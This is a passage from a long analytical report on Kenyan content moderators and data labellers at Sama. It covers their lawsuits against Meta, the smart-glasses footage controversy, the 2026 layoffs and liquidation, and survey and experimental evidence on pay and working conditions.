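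The delay has mostly hurt the claimants, because a large company can wait much longer than an unemployed moderator. Many of the claimants were foreigners whose permits depended on their jobs at Sama, and some were refugees who said they could not safely go home. Motaung warned the Court of Appeal in 2023 that he might lose his witnesses as Sama laid them off. Meta was entitled to appeal, and each side blamed the other for delays.

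### Two related lawsuits

The Nairobi office is also important to a separate lawsuit against Meta, which two Ethiopians and Kenya's Katiba Institute filed in the High Court in December 2022 over posts that spread during the war in Tigray. One of the Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg, is the son of a chemistry professor whom gunmen killed after Facebook posts called him a supporter of the Tigrayan rebels. The claimants want Meta to limit the spread of hateful posts, hire enough moderators who know the relevant languages, and create a $1.6 billion fund for victims. AP attributes the $1.6 billion claim to the moderators at Sama, probably by mistake.

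Meta argued that Facebook's terms of service require such disputes to go to an American court. The High Court rejected this argument in April 2025. It held that it had jurisdiction because Facebook was running a content review centre in Nairobi when the claimants filed their case (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). Meta was due back in court on 12 November 2026 to oppose the claimants' request to add evidence.

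This reasoning is easier to apply than an argument about virtual presence, because anyone can check whether an office was open. But workers often sue only after a contract has ended, so it could help Meta avoid later cases if other judges decide that the company is present only while a contractor is working for it in Nairobi.

Thirty more former Sama workers sued in 2026, as Muthoni (2026) reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. One, identified in court papers as MAE, says he was given only sexual material to label, some of it showing children, and that when he protested, Sama told him to sign an NDA. Others say that when they left, they had to promise to keep silent for five years. Sama had told staff that its work for Meta required confidentiality and that they must not speak to journalists.

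The 30 workers want 100 million shillings each, which would total 3 billion, not the 3.6 billion in the headline. They also want the court to declare the NDA void, which could matter to far more people than the money. Labellers who fear being sued over an NDA have had no judgment to rely on. If the workers win, the DLA could tell its members with much more confidence that they may talk about their jobs.

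### The psychiatric assessments

The Arendse claimants have filed medical evidence with the court. Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist, examined 140 of them about a year after they had stopped moderating Facebook. Many still had signs of PTSD and major depression, and he considered them in "a precarious emotional state", according to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*. Africa.com's *Ex-Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Meta Over PTSD from Graphic Content* reports that 81% had severe symptoms of PTSD. At least 40 claimants were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines such as sleeping pills, and some said their marriages had broken down, according to The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean*.

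These numbers come from people who were suing, and workers with serious symptoms may have been more likely to join the case or agree to an examination. But this could not explain the whole result. If 81% of the 140 had severe PTSD symptoms, that is about 113 people, or 43% of the roughly 260 moderators who faced dismissal, even if none of the others were ill.

That calculation assumes the diagnoses are accurate. Psychiatrists rely heavily on what patients report, and these patients had a financial reason to report more symptoms. Meta and Sama could ask the court to let their own expert examine the patients.

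The cause of the claimants' illness is harder to establish. Kanyanya could not compare their health with what it had been before they joined Sama, and he did not examine a similar group who had never moderated content. Some claimants had fled wars, and all were facing the loss of their jobs. Those from Ethiopia might have had symptoms even without working for Facebook, although the work could have made those symptoms much worse. One woman says in her sworn statement that most of what she reviewed each day came from the war in Tigray, and that she stood up and screamed when she first saw someone killed in a live video. Hellerstein's article opens with a moderator who saw his friends' faces within weeks of starting.

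Some records from before the lawsuits support the claimants. In November 2019, Lemma told her team leader that she was taking sleeping pills and asked for day shifts, which she got for one week. In October 2021 a different psychiatrist, Pius Kigamwa, diagnosed insomnia and also recommended day shifts. She could not have been exaggerating to help a case, because there was no case yet. But Kigamwa blamed her irregular hours, not the content, so his diagnosis better supports a complaint about Sama's shifts than a claim that Facebook posts traumatized her.

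Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the claims and say professionals looked after the moderators' mental health at work. The woman who screamed saw a counsellor that day. She says the counsellors were neither psychologists nor psychiatrists and mostly nodded while people talked for 30 to 45 minutes. The moderators also say their health insurance covered only 50,000 to 75,000 shillings, about a month's pay. The court can check the counsellors' qualifications and the insurance limits much more easily than it can decide what caused 140 people's illnesses.

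Facebook settled with moderators in the United States in 2020, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'They should care about us'*. Facebook had therefore been on notice of the danger for almost three years when Sama announced its exit, though the settlement does not prove that the work made the moderators ill.

### Scores and control of the work

Lemma says moderators had to handle 500 to 1,000 posts a day and average no more than 60 seconds on each. For a video, they watched the first and last 15 seconds before deciding whether to remove it. At 1,000 posts in an eight-hour day, a moderator would have had about 29 seconds for each, less than the time needed to watch those two clips. An activity code showed managers whether she was working or away from her desk.

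AlgorithmWatch collected more recent accounts of such targets through a survey circulated in encrypted WhatsApp and Telegram groups. Lawrence (not his real name), a moderator, said that his employer raised its targets for speed and accuracy at the same time, even for disturbing material. Another moderator, Vivian, said that workers could lose bonuses for disagreeing with an automated judgement of their work. Under such a system, a moderator who correctly recognizes a news report about a massacre could lose money if the software classifies it as hate speech.

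Both also spent time on the unpaid "bench". AlgorithmWatch calls this "entrapment" because workers must stay available and so cannot easily take another job. Vivian's employer never called her back. The article does not name the employers or include their replies, so it cannot show that Meta or Sama used the same methods.

Targets matter in the lawsuits because an employer normally decides how people do their work. Lemma says Meta controlled the training materials, the software, the standards, the number of moderators and their pay. Motaung's lawyers say Meta's software also tracked the moderators' screen time and movements during working hours. If the evidence supports these claims, Meta will find it hard to argue that it was only Sama's customer, but its defence is much stronger if Sama chose the targets and could have relaxed them.

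The companies' contract and internal messages would probably show who made these decisions. In 2022, Motaung formally asked Meta for documents about its relationship with Sama, and he says Meta did not provide them. He also asked the court to make sure Meta preserved its evidence. A year later, no judge had heard that request.

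## Meta's departure from Sama and the loss of 1,108 jobs

Sama stopped moderating Facebook posts in 2023 but went on labelling data for Meta. Sama's first labelling contract with Meta dates to 2017, according to Vota's *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (2026). By early 2026 Sama had several contracts with Meta. One was for labelling footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*.

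### What workers saw through the glasses

The glasses have a camera and a voice assistant, so a wearer can look at a building and ask what it is. Meta's AI can answer only if it recognizes what the camera records. Sama's workers in Nairobi created training examples for the model by watching clips, naming and sorting the objects in them, and describing what was happening.

On 27 February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published interviews with some of these workers. The workers had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, and some clips showed bank cards. One worker, quoted in Fortune (2026), thought the people filmed had no idea, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording". TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses* helped bring the story to African readers.

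A small light on the frame shows bystanders that the camera is on, but not that a stranger in Nairobi may later watch the video. Meta says it filters the footage before contractors see it, for instance by blurring faces, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Cuts Off 1,000 Kenyan Contractors*. The Next Web reports that workers could see faces. Both could be true if the software misses some of them. Blurring faces also doesn't hide naked bodies or bank cards.

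Britain's data protection regulator wrote to Meta in early March to ask how it handled the footage, and Kenya's regulator announced an investigation. In the United States, a law firm sued on behalf of consumers, arguing that Meta had falsely advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you". Meta had sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, so it had far more to lose from distrustful customers than from a dispute with one supplier. The regulators' inquiries and the lawsuit concerned people who bought the glasses or appeared in the footage, and none of them would compensate the workers who had to watch it.

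### How the contract ended

*How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) includes an interview with a dismissed Sama worker, whom Arends calls Grace, who worked from ten at night to six in the morning. Sama's software recorded her attendance, while Meta's software tracked everything from bathroom breaks to daily output. The moderators who are suing Meta describe similar monitoring and use it to argue that Meta also employed them.

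Grace says Meta emptied the work queues around midnight on the day the story came out. Managers then began looking for whoever had talked to the journalists. She remembers them saying, "if we find you, we are going to deal with you."

Meta says it paused its work with Sama while it looked into the workers' claims, which fits Grace's memory of the empty queues. She was still coming in for night shifts in April, so either some work had returned or Sama was paying people to wait.

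On 16 April Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi. According to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), Sama said that Meta had formally decided to end a major contract and that Sama had tried unsuccessfully to keep the work. Annepeace Alwala, who ran Sama's Kenyan operation, described the change as normal in an industry where "client programs evolve".

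Meta gave the BBC a much harsher explanation, saying that Sama "don't meet our standards". It did not say which standards or when it had reached that conclusion. Sama said it was "surprised and disappointed" and that nobody had told it of any failing.

Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of retaliating against the workers who had spoken out. He said the standards it was enforcing were "standards of secrecy". Meta did not respond to the accusation.

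### Did Meta leave because of the reports?

Meta says the reports led to the pause. The pause ended in the loss of the contract less than seven weeks after publication, so the reports very probably contributed to that too. But the claim that Meta left to punish workers for talking is only an allegation. Grace says Sama told staff that the exposé was the reason, but her managers may have been guessing, and they had an interest in blaming whoever leaked the story.

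Meta's explanation and Wambalo's may describe the same events. If Meta's standards include confidentiality, a worker who describes a clip to a journalist has broken them. Both explanations could then be true, because Sama would have fallen short of the standards when its workers spoke out. Meta may also have found an unrelated fault in how Sama protected the footage, but nobody can judge that fault until Meta describes it.

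Some headlines went beyond the evidence. WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* suggests that Sama dismissed the people who had complained. Most of the 1,108 workers had presumably never spoken to a journalist, and some may never have seen footage from the glasses, because Sama also labelled other material for Meta.

This makes the episode more discouraging for anyone thinking of speaking up. Workers who talk to a journalist normally risk only their own jobs, but those at other outsourcing firms can now reasonably fear that a newspaper interview will also put a thousand colleagues out of work.

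### What the law required of Sama

Sama said it was following section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act. This section requires an employer planning redundancies to tell the local labour officer the reasons and the number of jobs affected. The employer must also notify the workers' union, or write to each worker who does not belong to one. The Act requires at least a month's notice for union members, and Kenya's Court of Appeal has extended this to other employees. Judges have also held that employers must consult workers before the decision is final.

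When choosing whom to dismiss, the employer must consider length of service, skill, ability and reliability. It must then pay for unused leave, give a month's notice or a month's wages instead, and pay severance of at least 15 days' wages for each completed year of service.

The workers had six days' notice, according to The Next Web. ITWeb Africa's *Meta contract end sparks 1 100 Sama job cuts* also reported that the dismissals would take effect before the end of April. An employer can pay a month's wages instead of giving notice of dismissal, but it must still warn workers and the labour officer earlier, so that they have time to question the plan. Six days looks too short unless Sama had warned them before 16 April.

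Severance matters more to someone like Grace, who had worked for Sama for over a decade and earned 30,000 shillings (about $230) a month before tax. Ten years' service should entitle her to roughly five months' pay, or 150,000 shillings. But Sama had employed its staff on successive fixed-term contracts. If it counted only her latest contract, and that had lasted less than a year, it might decide it owed her no severance.

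"The only thing that they offered us was wellness," Grace told Arends, meaning counselling. She did not trust the counsellors because they had lunch with senior managers. If she meant that literally, Sama offered her no severance. According to a headline collected in Distill Intelligence's *Latest Sama News & Updates*, another dismissed worker complained that he received no compensation. Two complaints cannot establish what all 1,108 workers received, but payslips and bank records could. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that Sama had publicly promised counselling and "transition assistance". Sama did not answer Arends's questions.

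*Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, by the labour rights organization Equidem, calls on the Kenyan government to investigate whether Meta and Sama broke the rules on notice and consultation, though it does not claim to have found a breach. It also calls on both companies to ensure adequate severance.

In July, in a case that did not involve Sama, a Kenyan court made redundancies harder to justify. Ndege (2026), in *Kenya court says restructuring alone cannot justify layoffs*, reports that the ruling could affect start-ups. It would probably help Sama's workers less, because a company that has lost its largest piece of work has a better reason for dismissing people than one that has only restructured. The workers have a stronger complaint about how Sama carried out the dismissals.

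### After the dismissals

The DLA met many of the dismissed workers. Some planned to look for tasks on online platforms, and others were going to leave Nairobi because they could no longer afford to live there. Foreign workers were preparing to return to their home countries. The association told WageIndicator that these workers were extremely vulnerable and that many were turning to drink or drugs to cope.

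Dismissed workers who moved to a platform would trade a monthly wage for piece rates and unpaid waiting. The dismissed workers would also be competing with one another. Vota points out that earlier studies of Sama followed people who left one at a time while the company was hiring, so they show little about what happens when 1,108 people with the same skills look for work in the same month.

The association was trying to organize programmes for these workers and hoped that new employers would set up in Kenya after the summer. "But that's not the case yet," Kinyua said in June. The association also surveyed data workers during the layoffs, which gave it evidence for its campaign. It had too little money to support the dismissed workers and no power to make Sama negotiate the terms of dismissal.

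Its allies mostly put pressure on Meta and the government. Kings Korodi of Techworker Community Africa, a Nairobi advocacy group, told Arends that the government neglects labour protection because it wants to attract outsourcing investment. Kinyua argued that Meta would have paid and protected the workers better if it had employed them directly. In the moderators' case over the 2023 dismissals, a judge had temporarily blocked Sama from dismissing workers. The 2026 dismissals seem to have gone ahead, and in June Grace was still thinking about what to do next.

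### Sama's liquidation

In April Sama said it would continue data annotation and the evaluation of AI models. On 9 November Perrigo reported in TIME that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. He had seen a letter to creditors in which the company cited lawsuits. His report is the only known first-hand account of the letter, and the explanation is Sama's own account of its failure.

If Sama still had about 3,000 workers in Kenya in April, as it did in 2025, the liquidation threatened roughly 2,000 jobs there in addition to the 1,108.

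A liquidator normally takes control of a company, sells what it owns and divides the proceeds among its creditors. Creditors may petition a court to force a company into liquidation if it cannot pay its debts, according to allAfrica's *GT Flow, Formerly Twiga Foods, Placed Under Administration for Debt Recovery* (2026), a report on another Kenyan business. Workers are creditors too if the company owes them wages, leave or severance.

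Kenyan insolvency law gives these debts priority over most others, up to a limit for each worker. But the costs of the liquidation come first, and a lender with a claim on particular assets can usually take them. If any money is left, a dismissed labeller owed severance has a fair chance of getting some of it. An outsourcing firm may not leave much, because it mostly owns computers and contracts, and the contracts lose their value once nobody is there to do the work.

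The moderators suing over their mental health are in a weaker position, because compensation for an illness does not have the same priority as unpaid wages and no court has yet decided that Sama owes them any. A liquidator can reject an unproven claim. If a Kenyan court orders the liquidation, the moderators will also need the court's permission to continue their case against Sama.

Workers' chances of being paid may depend on which Sama company is closing. Muthoni identifies the Sama company in the 30 workers' lawsuit as Samasource Kenya EPZ, the Kenyan business that Motaung also sued. Nzomo (2026), in *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1,000 jobs after Meta ends contract*, attributes the April redundancies to the San Francisco company, Samasource Impact Sourcing Inc. If only the American company is in liquidation, American law will probably decide who gets paid first, and workers whose contracts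 were with the Kenyan company may have no direct claim on the American company's money. They could still pursue the Kenyan company, but it may have little money of its own once its parent stops sending it work.

Meta can afford to pay, but the April redundancies are not part of the two older moderator cases. The people Sama dismissed would have to bring their own claims and show that Meta was responsible for what they are owed. Techweez's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026) describes a statement, *How Kenya Is Paying for Meta's Unlawful Behaviour*, from The Oversight Lab, which is led by the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi. The Oversight Lab argues that outsourcing leaves workers to pursue the contractor while the client keeps the benefits. Sama may have no money left to pay workers whose claims are against it alone.

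### Did lawsuits and bad publicity destroy the jobs?

At a public meeting in December 2024, Kenya's President Ruto said that people had taken Sama to court and that it had been "about to relocate most of their operations to Uganda". *Kenya: the human cost of Big Tech's power*, an analysis by the Dutch research centre SOMO, quotes his promise to Sama's representative that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". He was referring to the business laws bill that the DLA opposed.

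The threat was credible because Sama already had operations in Uganda. SOMO also cites a media investigation that found Meta's moderation work had moved to Ghana after the trouble in Nairobi. Mutemi largely agrees with Ruto about how the companies behave. She sums up Meta's message to governments as "if you dare to hold us accountable, we will just move". She sees this as a reason for stronger accountability, while Ruto used it to justify protecting companies from lawsuits.

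However, Motaung had sued almost four years before Meta ended the contract, and Meta kept buying labelling from Sama throughout. If the lawsuits alone had been intolerable, Meta could have left much sooner. It left after a newspaper report embarrassed it in front of its customers. The workers' interviews made that report possible, but the scandal was mainly about privacy and would have been just as damaging if nobody at Sama had tried to form a union.

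The lawsuits may have done more harm after April. A company that has just lost a large part of its business needs new clients, lenders or a buyer, and any of them might hesitate over unresolved claims. The headline of Muthoni's article says the 30 workers who sued in 2026 are claiming 3.6 billion shillings, or about $28 million, though their individual claims add up to 3 billion. A court might eventually award them only a small fraction of that, but a buyer would have to consider the possibility of paying much more.

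Companies also predict losses that never happen. When Kenya proposed a 15% cap on the commission that ride-hailing companies take from drivers, Uber and Bolt warned that the cap would eliminate "tens of thousands of economic opportunities". The government settled on 18%. Uber went to court to block the rules but dropped the case and said it would comply. Labellers have more reason than drivers to take such warnings seriously, because their work is easier to move.

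The disputes at Sama have not deterred every investor. Arends mentions that ADEC Innovations, a Philippines-based outsourcing company, has pledged $10 million for Kenya, which the government links to 2,000 new jobs, nearly twice as many as Sama cut in April. The investment is still only a promise, and the jobs may not be in data work.

### Dependence on one client

Vota blames the job losses on Sama's reliance on Meta. Meta's decision to leave probably eliminated more than a third of Sama's jobs in Kenya. When Sama gave up its OpenAI contract in 2022, only about three dozen people were working on it, and Sama moved most of them to other, lower-paid projects. It had no other work for the 1,108 people who lost their jobs when Meta left.

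Nzomo calls this "concentration risk", the danger of depending on very few customers. The risk extends beyond Sama because Kenya's outsourcing industry relies on a few global technology companies, according to allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends*.

Sama was a leading example of impact sourcing, in which a company hires people from poor communities and presents the jobs as a way out of poverty. Vota promoted the idea in 2011. He now argues that two of its main supporters, the Rockefeller Foundation and the International Finance Corporation (the World Bank's arm for investing in private companies), failed to account for what would happen if a large client left. Rockefeller gave Sama's Kenyan work about $1.6 million between 2009 and 2015. Clients told researchers that the social benefit was "the cherry on top", which suggests that few would stay with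 a supplier because of it.

Sama could have made itself less dependent on Meta by refusing some of its work. But few companies buy labelling on that scale, and unless Sama had found other clients, many of the jobs lost in April would never have existed. Sama could more easily have saved money for severance during the contract or negotiated a longer notice period with Meta.

The reports about the glasses most likely prompted Meta to leave. So many jobs were lost because Sama depended heavily on Meta. A supplier with ten clients of equal size could have lost Meta over the same scandal and kept nine tenths of its work.

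### The records that could settle it

Meta's records would show when it decided that Sama was failing its standards. If it decided before 27 February, the newspaper reports were not the cause. If it decided afterwards, it would matter whether Meta objected to how Sama had handled the footage or to workers talking about it. If the glasses work moved to a cheaper country, that would suggest Meta had other motives as well, especially if it had been planning the move before the scandal.

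Sama's accounts would be the most useful evidence of what caused its liquidation. If Meta had supplied half of Sama's income and legal costs had taken a few per cent, the lost contract would explain the collapse much better than the lawsuits do. If other clients had left earlier and given the court cases as their reason, Sama's own explanation would be far more convincing. If similar firms in Nairobi that nobody has sued are losing clients just as fast, the cause is probably falling demand for this work or cheaper competition abroad.

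Sama's liquidator will need many of these accounts to work out what the company owes, and liquidators normally have to report to creditors. Dismissed workers who file claims for unpaid wages or severance may therefore learn more about why they lost their jobs than Meta or Sama has told them.

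## What surveys and an experiment show about pay and conditions

Dismissed workers can describe what went wrong in their own jobs, but their accounts don't show how common their experience is or whether people would be better off without this work. Two workers' organizations have helped researchers survey data workers about pay and hours. At Sama, economists ran an experiment with job applicants between 2017 and 2020, and labour researchers interviewed staff in 2023.

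### What data workers earn

The DLA and WageIndicator surveyed Kenyan data workers in the spring of 2026, around the time Sama dismissed 1,108 people. They received 57 responses, from roughly equal numbers of men and women. The average respondent was about 27, and most had a bachelor's degree. The two organizations presented preliminary results on 29 May at WageIndicator's online event *AI Runs on Human Labour* (2026).

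In the month before the survey, women earned an average of 21,850 shillings (about $169) from their main company or platform, and men earned 26,107 (about $202), at 129 shillings to the dollar. Over a 30-day month, that is $5.60 a day for women and $6.70 for men. For someone who works 22 days a month, it is $7.70 and $9.20 per working day. Press reports often describe Kenyan data workers as earning a few dollars a day, which is a little low for the average respondent, though some tasks pay much less. Kanyugi told WageIndicator about a platform that offered 30 cents for 1,000 tasks, which is about 11 cents an hour at ten seconds a task.

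The averages leave out income from second and third jobs. They are also based on fewer than 30 people of each sex, so one man who earned 100,000 shillings would raise the men's average by more than 2,500. WageIndicator mentions a few men who earned more than the rest by working very long hours, and two or three of them could account for most of the gap between men and women. Because the averages do not adjust for hours, they cannot confirm Kinyua's claim that women earn far less than men for work of the same quality, though she may be right.

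The association recruited respondents through its own channels, according to WageIndicator's *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya*. The 57 responses equal about 5% of its membership. People who follow a group that campaigns over pay may be less happy with their own pay than other data workers. But the survey may have missed some of the worst-off, such as people who lost their accounts and quit data work.

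Moderators seem to earn more than labellers. Pidoux and colleagues developed their questionnaire with the African Content Moderators Union during a seven-month project that ended in March 2025. The researchers based the questions on problems that union members described from their own jobs. The members then adjusted the pay brackets to local salaries and timed how long the questionnaire took. Of the 81 respondents, 67 were unemployed.

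Every question was optional, and 58 people answered the one about pay. Thirty-four had earned between $251 and $500 a month, nine had earned more, and eight had earned between $100 and $250. Five had earned less than $100, and two preferred not to say. Pidoux and colleagues put the share who earned $500 or less at 72.4%, but that figure leaves out the five who earned less than $100. Including them raises the share to 81%, or 47 of 58.

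The two surveys covered different jobs. Most of the moderators had worked in offices, while the DLA's survey also reached people on task platforms. Pay varied widely even within Sama, which had employed both the lowest earners in the moderators' questionnaire and all nine who earned more than $500.

### Earning the minimum and still falling short

When WageIndicator announced its survey, it described data workers' pay as generally "(far) below standard". After adjusting for hours, it found that 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. This finding is more believable because it is more favorable to the industry than the partners had expected.

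Kenya sets minimum wages by occupation, and none is specifically for data work. In April 2026, the monthly minimum in Nairobi was 16,114 shillings for a cleaner or general worker, 20,848 for a junior clerk and 24,818 for a clerk, according to WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage*. WageIndicator does not say which of these rates it used for the survey.

Working hours probably explain why more women than men reached the minimum even though men earned more on average. A normal 45-hour week comes to about 195 hours a month. At the same hourly rate, a man who worked 229 hours for 26,107 shillings would have earned only about 22,200 in a normal month, barely more than the average woman.

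Because the minimum wage does not depend on what a family needs, WageIndicator also compared the respondents' pay with its Living Tariff, the amount a self-employed worker must earn to live decently and cover the costs of the work. None of the women and only two in ten men (about six men in this small sample) earned that much.

According to WageIndicator's *Living Tariff*, the calculation has four parts:

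1. A living wage, which covers food, housing, transport, health care, education and other basics for a family, plus 5% for unexpected expenses.
2. The cost of equipment, such as a laptop and an internet connection, spread over the time it lasts.
3. The cost of unpaid working time, such as training, administration and looking for tasks.
4. Income tax and social security, including the share that an employer would normally pay.

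Workers with unpaid hours need a higher rate for their paid ones. WageIndicator's *Living Tariff Tool*, a demonstration from February 2024, starts from a gross living wage of 51,868 shillings a month in one region of Kenya. Over 195 paid hours, that is about 266 shillings an hour. If 20 of those hours are unpaid, the worker needs about 296 shillings for each paid hour, before adding the cost of a laptop. The average man in the survey would have earned about 134 shillings an hour in a normal month. The demonstration's final figure would not apply to a labeller because its example is a motorcycle courier.

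A worker can earn the minimum wage and still fall short of a living wage. Suppose a worker in Nairobi earned 25,000 shillings in April 2026, just above the clerk's minimum. Techweez (2025) calculates that someone on this wage takes home 20,745 shillings after income tax, health insurance, pension contributions and the housing levy. The Global Living Wage Coalition's *Living Wage for Lake Naivasha, Kenya* (2025) puts the cost of a basic but decent life for a family of five in that area at 56,762 shillings a month. It assumes 1.69 workers per family, so each must bring home about 33,600 shillings.

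For a home worker, the table adds 5,000 shillings a month in assumed costs: 1,000 for a laptop that lasts three years, 3,000 for internet and 1,000 for electricity. It also applies the same assumed deductions to both workers.

| Monthly budget, in shillings | Office worker | Home worker |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pay | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Tax and other deductions | −4,255 | −4,255 |
| Laptop, internet and electricity | 0 | −5,000 |
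| Left to live on | 20,745 | 15,745 |
| Share of the family's basic costs | 33,600 | 33,600 |
| Shortfall | 12,855 | 17,855 |

Kanyugi described the same problem to WageIndicator: "once you start adding costs, 200 dollars doesn't go very far." The shortfall would probably be larger in Nairobi, where rents tend to be higher than around Lake Naivasha.

However, the result depends heavily on family size. A single 27-year-old who shares a flat might manage on 20,745 shillings and even save a little. WageIndicator bases its housing costs on a three-bedroom flat, and its tool has no setting for the number of people a worker supports. Many people in Nairobi fall short of this standard. Radio Generation's *Nairobi residents struggle as essentials swallow household income* cites official statistics showing that most of the city's households spend less than 46,355 shillings a month, though many of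 them have fewer than five members. Someone earning less than the Living Tariff may therefore be no poorer than their neighbours.

WageIndicator also designed the Living Tariff for self-employed people. Employees of outsourcing firms do not have to buy an office computer or pay the employer's share of social security, so an ordinary living wage would be a fairer benchmark for their pay. The preliminary results do not give separate figures for employees and platform workers.

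The general minimum wage has since risen 12% to 18,047 shillings, according to WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage Increased in Kenya from 01 May 2026* (2026). If the clerk's rate rose by the same percentage, the 25,000 shillings in the budget would now be about 2,800 below it. Fewer data workers may therefore earn the minimum now than when the DLA surveyed them.

### Long hours, paid and unpaid

Some men in the DLA's survey reported 229 hours of paid work in a month, or about 53 hours a week. Mwaura, the experienced labeller whom WageIndicator interviewed, said some people sit in a chair for 16 or 18 hours a day, and Kanyugi had heard of 20-hour days. Eighteen hours a day for 22 days would be 396 hours a month. Some people probably work such days when tasks are plentiful or they have several jobs, as Asia did, but the reported hours do not suggest that this is normal.

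Women did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month, and 28% of men said they had spent time on unpaid training, administration or contact with clients. Because the first figure is in hours and the second is a share of workers, they do not show whether women or men did more unpaid work. For someone paid for 195 hours a month, 20 unpaid hours would cut pay per hour worked by about 9%.

Among the moderators, 27 of 61 had contracts for more than eight hours a day, but 38 of 62 said they worked more than eight. At Sama, 11 of the 24 people with contracts for six to eight hours said they worked more than eight. Pidoux and colleagues conclude that overwork was routine. Some respondents may have counted their breaks, since one manager described a nine-hour day that included an hour of rest. But one moderator told the researchers that she had nine-hour days with breaks of only five minutes.

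Six in ten respondents to the DLA's survey found the work mentally exhausting. Exhaustion was more common among those aged 30 or over and those who felt very insecure about their jobs. Nine in ten respondents were worried about their future, including everyone aged 30 or over. Many in this older group had families or were the main earners, but the average age of respondents was 27, so the group cannot have been large.

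The layoffs at Sama almost certainly increased these fears, but job insecurity was already a common complaint. In the moderators' questionnaire, which closed a year earlier, 47 of 63 people named sudden termination as a problem. The most common complaints were low pay (56) and emotional stress (54), and 47 people complained about a lack of psychological support.

Respondents picked these problems from a list based on the union members' experiences, and Pidoux and colleagues say their sample is not representative. Workers' organizations recruited the respondents to both surveys, and some people may have answered both, so the DLA's survey is not fully independent confirmation.

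### An experiment with applicants to Sama

Neither survey can show what the respondents would have earned in another job. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, came much closer to answering this by choosing at random which job applicants got help from Sama. Those who did and those who didn't should otherwise have had similar prospects.

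The economists began in 2017 with 1,115 people who had applied for Sama's free course in digital skills. Applicants had to be between 18 and 35, have finished secondary school and speak English. About 60% were unemployed. The course ran five hours a day for ten days and taught basic computer skills, data labelling and how to look for work.

One group of 286 people took the course but could not apply to Sama afterwards. Another 548 took it and were referred for a job at Sama's Nairobi office, but they still had to pass an interview and other checks. The remaining 281, the comparison group, got neither the course nor a referral. The referral group was larger because Sama won a big contract during the study and needed staff, so for three months it put everyone who got a place on the course in that group.

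Interviewers phoned the participants about 16 months after they joined and again after about two and a half years. The table gives the second survey's results, with the economists' estimated effects added to the comparison group's averages.

| After about two and a half years | Comparison group | Training only | Training and referral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Monthly earnings, in shillings | 13,440 | 15,474 | 18,413 |
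| Unemployed | 30% | 29% | 20% |
| Hours worked per week | 27.3 | 28.0 | 33.4 |

The referral group earned 37% more than the comparison group, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 59%. The gain was 60% for women and 26% for men. People in the referral group also had more savings and rated their lives half a point higher on a ten-point scale.

The 37% gain in earnings is an average for the whole referral group, but only about half of the group ever worked at Sama. If the referral helped only those who got a job there, their gain was about twice as large, or roughly 10,000 shillings a month. Sama's main benefit was that it gave people steady work. Much of the increase came from the referral group working 22% more hours, and its earnings per hour rose by only about 12%.

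An experiment with tech training and job referrals for young people in Kenya found no clear effect on earnings from training alone, but it was too small to rule out a benefit. The training-only group earned about 2,000 shillings more than the comparison group, and the true effect could lie anywhere between a loss of 10% and a gain of 41%. *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes such experiments, is therefore a little too strong in stating that training alone did not increase earnings.

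At first, the training-only group even seemed to do worse than the comparison group, earning less after 16 months on one of the economists' two measures. The economists suspect that the course raised people's hopes of an office job without helping them find one, so some waited instead of taking other work. Men later found jobs in other industries and caught up, but women did not clearly recover.

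Former Sama workers earned about 8,200 shillings a month more than the comparison group, almost as large a gain as current staff had. Atkin and colleagues take this as a sign that experience at Sama was useful elsewhere, which contradicts Mwaura's view that other employers see no value in data work. But neither hiring nor leaving was random. Sama picked people who passed its tests, and some of them may have left because they had found something better.

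At the first follow-up, people in the referral group were about 29 percentage points less likely to answer than those in the comparison group, partly because they were busy at work. About 85% of each group answered the final survey, so those results are more reliable. About a fifth of the final interviews took place after Kenya introduced Covid-19 restrictions in March 2020. Sama's staff could work from home, and the referral group's income held up while the comparison group's fell. The main results were similar when the interviews held after the restrictions began were excluded.

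The experiment covered people who labelled and sorted data, mostly images, so it provides little evidence about the work of reviewing material that shows beheadings or child abuse. It also measured only the gain to the people Sama hired. Sama would have filled most of these jobs anyway, and it may have rejected some applicants because others were referred.

### Inside Sama's offices in 2023

Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023), in *The poverty of ethical AI*, describe Sama much more critically. The researchers, from the universities of Essex and Oxford, visited two Sama offices in Nairobi and one in Gulu, Uganda, in April and May 2023 as part of the Fairwork project. They watched people work, read company documents and interviewed 46 workers and managers.

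Sama had volunteered for the study and arranged most of the interviews in its own meeting rooms, and its managers had personally invited some of the workers. This should have made the interviews more favourable to the company, so the complaints in them deserve extra weight. The researchers also found current and former workers without Sama's help and did not identify them to the company. That group included dismissed Facebook moderators, who had more reason to be critical.

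Sama advertised that it paid a living wage, which its own staff had calculated at 27,469 shillings a month in Kenya for 2022. One labeller showed the researchers a payslip with a base wage of 23,805 shillings, 13% less. Another reported earning 28,000, and a third said that newcomers started on 20,000. One senior employee was not surprised by the gap, and explained that "this is a business". Another, a senior manager, said that everyone reached the living wage once Sama counted benefits and bonuses.

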